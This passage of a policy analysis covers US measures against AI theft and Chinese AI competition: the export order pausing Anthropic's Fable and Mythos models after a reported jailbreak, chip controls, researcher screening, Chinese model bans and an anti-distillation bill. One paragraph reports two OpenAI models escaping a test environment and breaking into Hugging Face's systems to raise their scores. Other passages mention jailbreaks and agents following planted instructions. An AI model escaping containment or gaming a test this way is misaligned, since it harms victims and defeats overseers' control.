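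Both grounds require an export. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department applied this idea to the use of a model, although customers receive only its answers, not its weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

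The department's best reply would be that distillation turns access into a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code it can run. The rules do not count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department would have a much stronger case for controlling weights, because someone who receives them has the technology itself.

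The order was also far broader than the danger it cited. The military-intelligence rule covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world, including Britain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" because the same administration was willing to let China buy advanced AI chips. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it.

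No court settled the question, so the department could try the same thing again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it had Fable back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why did the government act?

Lutnick did not explain in the letter what prompted the order. Its legal basis suggested a concern about foreign military intelligence, while Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly blamed the jailbreak and said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Albergotti's unnamed source also mentioned an unconfirmed suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Kessler later said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks.

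Some observers suspected a political motive for the export controls. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the controls. The public evidence is not enough to establish his motives or Lutnick's, but it shows how serious the reported jailbreak was.

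Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside specialists who knew the details mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).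 If they are right, blocking this use of Fable only denied Chinese hackers help that they could get from a Chinese model.

Officials had a better argument for delay. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks many dangerous abilities at once, and an administration official told Axios that the government wanted to harden its own systems before models as capable as Mythos spread. That argument would justify a pause even if Amazon's jailbreak was minor, but it would apply equally to any American lab with a model that strong. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had tested other models against the same standard, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

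### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

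Officials may have been worried about who was using Mythos 5 as well as about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had been their main worry, this order of release would be strange, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Semafor reports that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, a concern that a list of approved users addresses directly.

Lutnick withdrew the order for both models on 30 June. Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address the models' security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power. None of the published terms specifically concerned protecting the weights from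 theft.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have threatened those plans. Anthropic may therefore have made its promises as much because of commercial pressure as because it agreed with the government.

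The export control order also changed how other labs release models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which labs can give officials a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't take part in the system, so it is less voluntary than it was.

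### What the shutdown cost

| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | At least 14 days |
| Other Mythos partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June |
| General customers | Fable 5 | About 18 days |

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, although Anthropic said it had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available, so most users lost only Fable's advantage over the next best model.

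Security teams had more to lose from the shutdown. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos earlier in June, though Anthropic had given the new version to only some of its partners. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. They worried less about the lost weeks than about the precedent. They feared that if the government punishes a lab because its model can find security flaws, labs may remove an ability that defenders need. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unfixed because of the shutdown.

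Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission said such measures must not discriminate. The Commission had published its plan for more European chips, data centres and AI on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the shutdown strengthened an existing policy. Europe has no frontier lab of its own to switch to.

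Chinese labs were better placed to win customers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports a surge in June. By July, Chinese models handled about 60% of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). But the shift had started months earlier. Quartz (2026) reports that the Chinese share had been above 30% every week since 8 February and had already reached 46% in one week. Price was a strong reason to switch, since Chinese models on OpenRouter cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones, and new Chinese models also came out around the same time. The order may have added to the shift, but the size of its effect cannot be determined from these figures.

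OpenRouter's figures also overstate how far American business has moved. If Chinese models handle 60% of the text at a quarter of the American price, they account for only about 27% of the spending. Many companies also bypass OpenRouter and buy directly from American labs. Spending data from the payments company Ramp show a smaller change. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated, while the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering Chinese and other open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026).

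### What could the order have prevented?

The order could have helped most by keeping Chinese hackers or weapons researchers from covertly using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the models were seven months ahead of China's best, and the advantage of using them shrank steadily to zero over that time, losing access for the first 18 days would remove about 16% of the total benefit to those users. But American defenders also lost access during those weeks, and Fable's safeguards already blocked much of what a hacker would want.

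The order did much less to stop distillation. Alibaba and Moonshot were mostly copying other Claude models, which the order did not cover, so both labs could have continued throughout the shutdown.

The only part of the order that could have helped prevent theft of the weights was the ban on foreign staff, which could have kept a foreign spy inside Anthropic away from the models. Lutnick lifted it for Mythos 5 after two weeks. The weights stayed on servers that the best state hackers could probably break into. A lasting ban on access could have made stealing the weights more attractive, as could a block on distillation.

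## What do restrictions on chips, people and Chinese models cost?

Limits on advanced chips slow Chinese AI as a whole, but they also cost American companies sales and would hardly affect a spy agency that needs only 100 chips to run a stolen model. Treating Chinese-born researchers as suspects has caught few spies and pushed away scientists American labs want. Banning Chinese models from sensitive government systems is easier to justify, though it would not stop anyone from stealing American ones. A bill to punish distillation won unanimous support in committee but was still waiting for a vote in mid-November 2026.

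### Telling security from protectionism

Governments often defend protectionist measures on security grounds, and genuine security measures often make somebody money. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the measure block a specific way in which China could get American AI or use AI to do harm?
- Would it work, once the people it targets have adapted to it?
- Would a cheaper or narrower measure do nearly as well?
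- Do domestic firms profit from it?

The steel tariffs of 2018 are a useful example from outside AI. President Trump imposed them on national security grounds, and they soon covered Canada, an ally and a steel supplier. The danger was vague, and his defence secretary had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel production. American steelmakers gained from the tariffs.

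People who profit from a restriction may be right about the threat, but their claims should be checked against independent evidence. A restriction can also cost domestic firms a lot of money and do nothing for security, which makes it a mistake rather than protectionism.

### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, to slow its military modernisation. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that exchanged data with each other more slowly, to stay within the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800. In October 2023 BIS stopped relying on connection speed and began measuring computing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An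 Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the limits on equipment and added the fast memory that AI chips need.

President Biden's last big rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It was the only rule in this series to control the weights of advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.

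In January 2026 the administration loosened the limits on chips too. BIS had by default refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, and it now decides case by case (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. The US government takes 25% of the sales, and China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy. An outside laboratory must test the chips, and buyers may not use them for military purposes (iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*).

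Chinese companies had also found that they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule barred shipments to other countries "for" a Chinese company, but it did not clearly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

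A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to such companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

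### What the chip controls achieve

Chip controls limit what China can do with a stolen model, but they don't prevent the theft, and they also slow Chinese labs that steal nothing. They would barely affect a covert operation running a stolen model on about 100 chips. A Chinese customer can still rent seven times that number abroad without triggering the new rule, though a spy agency would prefer chips in China, where no foreign provider could monitor it. The controls matter much more for training new models, serving a whole economy, or running the experiments that automated research would need.

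The restrictions seem to work for those purposes, though imperfectly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The American lead may now be growing, partly because Chinese labs have lost rented chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move their training to chips at home and use foreign ones to answer customers' questions, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would fit the new rule, since training needs thousands of connected chips, while a company can answer questions from many small, separate sites.

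Smuggling is the biggest leak in the chip controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling (a rough assumption), that is about a million chips, a large part of any estimate of China's total. NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot, one of China's best AI labs, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot got hardware that the controls were meant to deny it.

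Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought heavily from Nvidia, allegedly helped restricted chips reach China. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair involving an executive who used to work at Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of both parties now want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

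Legal sales could weaken the restrictions more than smuggling does. Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, calculated that the January rule would allow about two million H200-class chips into China, as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company had at the time. That would add about 70% to the stock that ChinaTalk estimates China had in the spring of 2026, and it is twice the number of chips that the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese companies use abroad. If the US government approved all those sales and blocked rentals, China would still have access to more chips than before.

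### What the chip controls cost

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025 at about $27,000 each, which comes to at least $54 billion. A ban would cost Nvidia less than that. The company had only 700,000 in stock, and it could have sold many of them to other customers because demand elsewhere was strong enough to push up rental prices. Washington also can't recover sales that Beijing blocks. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report in *The Information* cited by Deccan Chronicle.

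SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Some of the delayed business may go ahead with other customers. The rule also creates a lot of paperwork, because data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and sometimes who their customers' customers are.

David Sacks has argued that selling American chips to China weakens Huawei, because Chinese firms that can buy from Nvidia have less reason to improve the alternative. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. But Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and it kept steering companies towards Chinese chips even after Washington offered the H200. Huawei is also short of fast memory, so it can't quickly make more chips to meet extra demand. Its output is still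 a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, and the added demand has not yet reduced the US lead much. The lead could shrink more over ten years if Chinese suppliers learn to make what they now have to import.

China's commerce ministry also threatened on 17 November to retaliate if Washington kept the rental rule (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Two days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump said that week that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The US-China tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

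The basic chip controls do not look protectionist, since they hurt Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies, which campaigned against them. But American AI labs benefit when their Chinese rivals lack chips, and Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits, so its claims about the value of the controls need independent support. Khan's estimate and the testimony of DeepSeek's founder provide some.

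Two details do look commercial. The 25% fee raises money but doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military. And companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence for the five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. American firms may be easier to supervise, but the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over, for example, a Japanese company in Malaysia, which would need the licence even if it checked its customers just as carefully. The separate limit on rentals to Chinese companies has no such exemption.

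WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. Like the Claude order in June, the rule contradicts the bureau's earlier advice, and Congress still hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act. A company that sued might get part of the rule struck down.

### Chinese-born researchers

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best evidence on what happens when a government looks for spies among scientists with ties to China. *MIT Technology Review*'s 2021 database of the prosecutions listed 77 cases against about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then.

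The conviction figure makes the department look slightly worse than it should, because some defendants were hackers in China whom American courts could not try, and other cases were still open. But the cases against academics went badly. In many of them, prosecutors accused a professor of hiding Chinese funding or a Chinese post on a form, without alleging any theft of secrets. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his Chinese income.

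Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the country. Anxious academics may have been more likely to respond. But a 2024 brief from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets probably explain some of the rise.

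The United States has a lot to lose in AI from restrictions on Chinese researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from Chinese universities, while 37% had American first degrees. Most of the Chinese researchers have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in late 2025.

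Officials who drive out a loyal researcher can cause the transfer they fear, because the researcher takes years of know-how along. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government took away his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

The insider risk is still real. Linwei Ding copied Google's plans for most of a year, and China's security services can threaten an employee's relatives in China, which most other countries' services would not do. But nationality is a poor way to find the rare thief. Suppose a lab has 1,000 Chinese-born employees, two of whom are stealing, and its screening catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 innocent people and one or two thieves. These numbers are invented, but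 any screening for something rare has this problem. Screening only Chinese-born employees would also miss people like Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI.

Existing rules vary in how precisely they target spying. A 2020 proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with links to China's "military-civil fusion" programme, through which civilian institutions help the armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, most of whom would never have had access to secrets. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That September Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.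 The fee applies to every nationality, so it is a labour-market measure that does little about spying.

Since April 2025, citizens of China and a few other countries have needed a waiver to enter the non-public parts of America's nuclear weapons laboratories. This rule passes the test more easily because it protects specific buildings that hold specific secrets. An AI lab could similarly run background checks on the few people who can copy its weights and require a second person to approve every access. Such rules would have been more likely to stop Ding than a visa ban, and they work against thieves of any nationality.

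### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb told them that it used Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere had built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families. The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DeepSeek is already excluded from civilian federal agencies.

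Using a Chinese model and having an American one stolen are separate risks. A company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers gives China no American secrets, and banning Qwen would not protect Anthropic's weights from hackers. Garbarino and Moolenaar also object that some Chinese labs distilled American models. If so, the copying happened before Airbnb downloaded any model. A ban might punish the labs by reducing the use of their models, but they would keep what they had learned.

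The risk of using a Chinese model depends on where it runs.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the company's data | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's servers | The developer, and the Chinese state if it asks | The developer could change the model or cut off access |
| An American cloud company's servers | The cloud company | The weights could contain hidden flaws |
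| The company's own servers | Nobody outside | The weights could contain hidden flaws |

Some evidence points to security flaws in DeepSeek's models. CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security holes when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The firm suspected that this was an unintended effect of political training. That year, NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. Either result would give an electricity company good reason to worry, though neither proves sabotage.

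The House investigation added little to this. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls its account of the risks "a bit handwavy" because it warns of problems that ordinary security checks might miss, which any model could have. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted, checks model files for tampering, and uses overlapping safeguards. Those precautions would also help against a badly made American model.

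Dependence on Chinese models is a slower danger. CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage even if it never tampers with one. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) describes how low prices attract users, whose improvements attract more users. By March, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Qwen. Beijing could tell its labs to stop publishing new models, but it could not switch off copies that Americans had already downloaded. An American company would have months to find a replacement, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June.

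#### The price of switching

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House investigation, but the difference is usually smaller. At OpenRouter's discounts of 60% to 90%, a company that spends $1 million a year on Chinese models would pay $2.5 million to $10 million for the same number of tokens from a top American model, or $30 million at the extreme. The real increase could be well below these figures, because a stronger model may need fewer attempts and a cheaper American model might be good enough. Companies that run Chinese models on their own machines pay for chips and staff instead of tokens, and Uren notes that the investigators did not calculate that cost.

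A company that switches from a Chinese model also has to redo any training it has added. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". And it isn't always clear which models are Chinese. If Congress counted models built on Chinese ones as Chinese, a federal contractor's programmers might have to give up Cursor, although an American company makes it. The American Inkling model, which was trained partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi, would be even harder to classify.

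In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts a huge public library of AI models, used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, to investigate and contain a break-in. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would improve their scores. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, GLM succeeded where several leading hosted models struggled. Safeguards may partly explain this, because hosted models often block requests that look like hacking, even from a victim trying to understand an attack.

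One incident doesn't show that Chinese models are generally better for defence. An American open-weight model of the same quality would have done just as well, and Z.ai is among the labs accused of copying American models. But a ban in critical infrastructure would take this option away from hospitals and power companies in an emergency. In a July letter to DoorDash, Garbarino and Moolenaar conceded that Chinese models can be cheaper and easier to customise, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

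A ban in federal systems that handle sensitive data passes the test fairly well, since the government can afford more and a hidden flaw there could do great harm. The case is weaker for contractors' less sensitive work, where running the model on American servers and checking its output would remove much of the risk for less money. American labs would gain customers from any ban. Uren most likes the recommendation to build up American open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on China without forcing anyone to switch.

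### A law against distillation

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would have the government identify anyone covertly extracting the abilities of closed American models and publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Those listed could then face two penalties, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. The Commerce Department could add them to its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending them American technology without a licence. The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it.

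The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* then listed votes in both chambers as pending, and in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The government would spend about $35 million on the bill by 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). That figure excludes any costs to companies and researchers.

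The administration doesn't need the bill to act. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft. An Entity List designation could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services, according to NDTV. But the chip rules already bar it from getting the best American chips legally. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and is now China's leading maker of AI chips. Blocking sanctions would do more harm, especially to companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu that have sold shares to international investors in Hong Kong.

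Sanctions could also affect American users. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so by itself it would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi. Blocking sanctions forbid most dealings with a company, and lawyers would have to work out whether that includes running its free model. A cautious business might stop using the model before that was settled.

Critics of the bill think it defines the offence too loosely. It relies heavily on whether someone broke a provider's terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. Under the bill, the government could list a company based largely on the claims of its American competitor. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out a narrower definition that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also describes proposals to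 publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company and to explicitly protect safety research and open-source development.

Ordinary distillation is common in AI research. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used it to develop its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI sells tools for it, as CNAS points out. The bill targets foreign "entities of concern", so an American university is unlikely to be listed, but it could still suffer indirectly. A professor might avoid working with a Chinese university for fear that a shared dataset of model answers would later look like extraction. Providers might also demand more identification or hide more of their models' reasoning from all users.

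Some measures would do less harm than these restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about suspected distillers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. CNAS explains that this isn't enough, because a distiller can spread its requests across several companies, and Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their questions with model developers. Passing on warning signs such as payment details and sudden bursts of traffic would catch more distillers, but would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

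The AI Cyber Defense Act, which a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced on 22 October, takes this gentler approach. It would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The standards wouldn't punish anyone, but they would make distillation harder for every lab that tries it, including those Washington can't identify, and give Beijing less reason to retaliate.

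Unlike many security measures, H.R. 8283 targets a specific and well-documented route. It would also benefit American labs, which worry that cheap imitations will take their customers. In September, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its security agencies to intervene in ordinary business on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Requiring proof of fraud and publishing the evidence would be the best answer to that charge.

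Xinhua reported that the ministry has also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. The ministry did not say what they would be. During the 2025 trade dispute, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and caused shortages at foreign carmakers, so Chinese retaliation for sanctions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with AI.

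## How should the risk be weighed against the cost of protection?

A protective measure is worthwhile if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Better lab security and insider controls meet that test under almost any view of China, while nationality bans rarely do. Chip controls meet it mainly for people who think Chinese AI is dangerous even without theft.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and lowers the annual chance that China steals a frontier model's weights from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Let *H* be the counterfactual harm of a theft, meaning the damage beyond what China could have done with AI it had built, bought or downloaded. The measure pays if

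(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*

For example, a security programme might cost $4 billion a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 6%. It would prevent one theft every 25 years on average, at a total cost of $100 billion. The programme is therefore worth the money if a theft would do more than $100 billion of harm.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this method to American spending after 9/11. Nobody could count the attacks that the new spending had prevented, so they calculated how many there would have to be without it to justify the cost. Domestic counterterrorism spending had risen by about $75 billion a year, and they put the total losses from 9/11 at about $200 billion. If the extra money halved the risk, it would pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out three attacks of that size every four years, which they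 found implausible. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget had to prevent only one such attack every 60 years to pay for itself, which they thought some people might accept.

The $100 billion in the example is half their figure for 9/11. An ordinary frontier model loses its advantage within months, so stealing one would probably do less than $100 billion in harm. Stealing a model that could break into well-defended networks or automate AI research might do more.

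### Which numbers are guesses?

All the numbers in the $4 billion example are invented, and the chance of theft would be the hardest to estimate. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so analysts have no past rate to use. But Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that insiders believe foreign states steal weights regularly. Suppose the $4 billion programme stops two thefts in five, however many there would be without it.

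| Annual chance of theft without the programme | With the programme | Harm per theft at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | $1 trillion |
| 10% | 6% | $100 billion |
| 50% | 30% | $20 billion |

The share of thefts a programme would stop is also a guess, based on expert opinion rather than counts of attacks. Labs know what they spend on guards, staff and hardware, but the losses from slower research are harder to estimate, and the harm from a theft is harder still. Mahmood, who works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, concedes that the gains from each kind of theft are difficult to quantify. He wants Congress to request a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US spy agencies. It would cost very little compared with what is at stake in the decisions it could improve.

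Officials sometimes say that secret evidence would settle the matter. Mueller and Stewart are sceptical of such claims. They quote the reporter Dana Priest, who often heard officials talk about terrorist plots they had secretly stopped, asked for examples to publish, and got none. Their scepticism applies less well to stolen weights, because copying a file, unlike a bombing, may leave no trace. Still, officials who want money or new powers based on secret evidence could at least show it to the congressional committees that oversee the spy agencies.

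### What changes the answer

The total advantage from stealing an ordinary model grows roughly with the square of the American lead. If a theft does $100 billion of harm when the lead is seven months, the harm for other leads is as follows.

| US lead | Harm of a theft | Most worth paying each year to cut the chance by four points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $33 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 7 months | $100 billion | $4 billion |
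| 9 months | $165 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 18 months | $661 billion | $26 billion |

These figures are too low for a model that can do AI research, because its value to the thief could keep growing after the theft. They are too high if China is about to build an equivalent model. If there is a 50% chance that a Chinese lab will match the model before the thief gets any real use out of it, the expected harm at a seven-month lead falls to $50 billion, and the four-point cut is worth only $2 billion a year. The gain from theft would also shrink if an American company published the weights of an equally good model.

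The value of stealing a model also depends on how much it costs to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead improve their models by using far more compute to answer each question. A thief would still have to pay to run the model and would save only the cost of training, which the paper says falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a theft that would save $400 million today would save $25 million two years from now. But labs are still increasing their spending on training. The argument also assumes that the thief could have trained the model itself and wants to use it on a large scale, whereas a spy agency might need only a hundred chips.

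A small chance of disaster can also account for most of the average harm. Suppose 95% of thefts would do $20 billion of harm and 5% would do $2 trillion. The average is $119 billion, which justifies the $4 billion programme, even though the harm from 19 out of 20 thefts would be too small to justify it. Much of the disagreement about protecting AI is about how likely the worst case is.

### The case for protecting the whole lead

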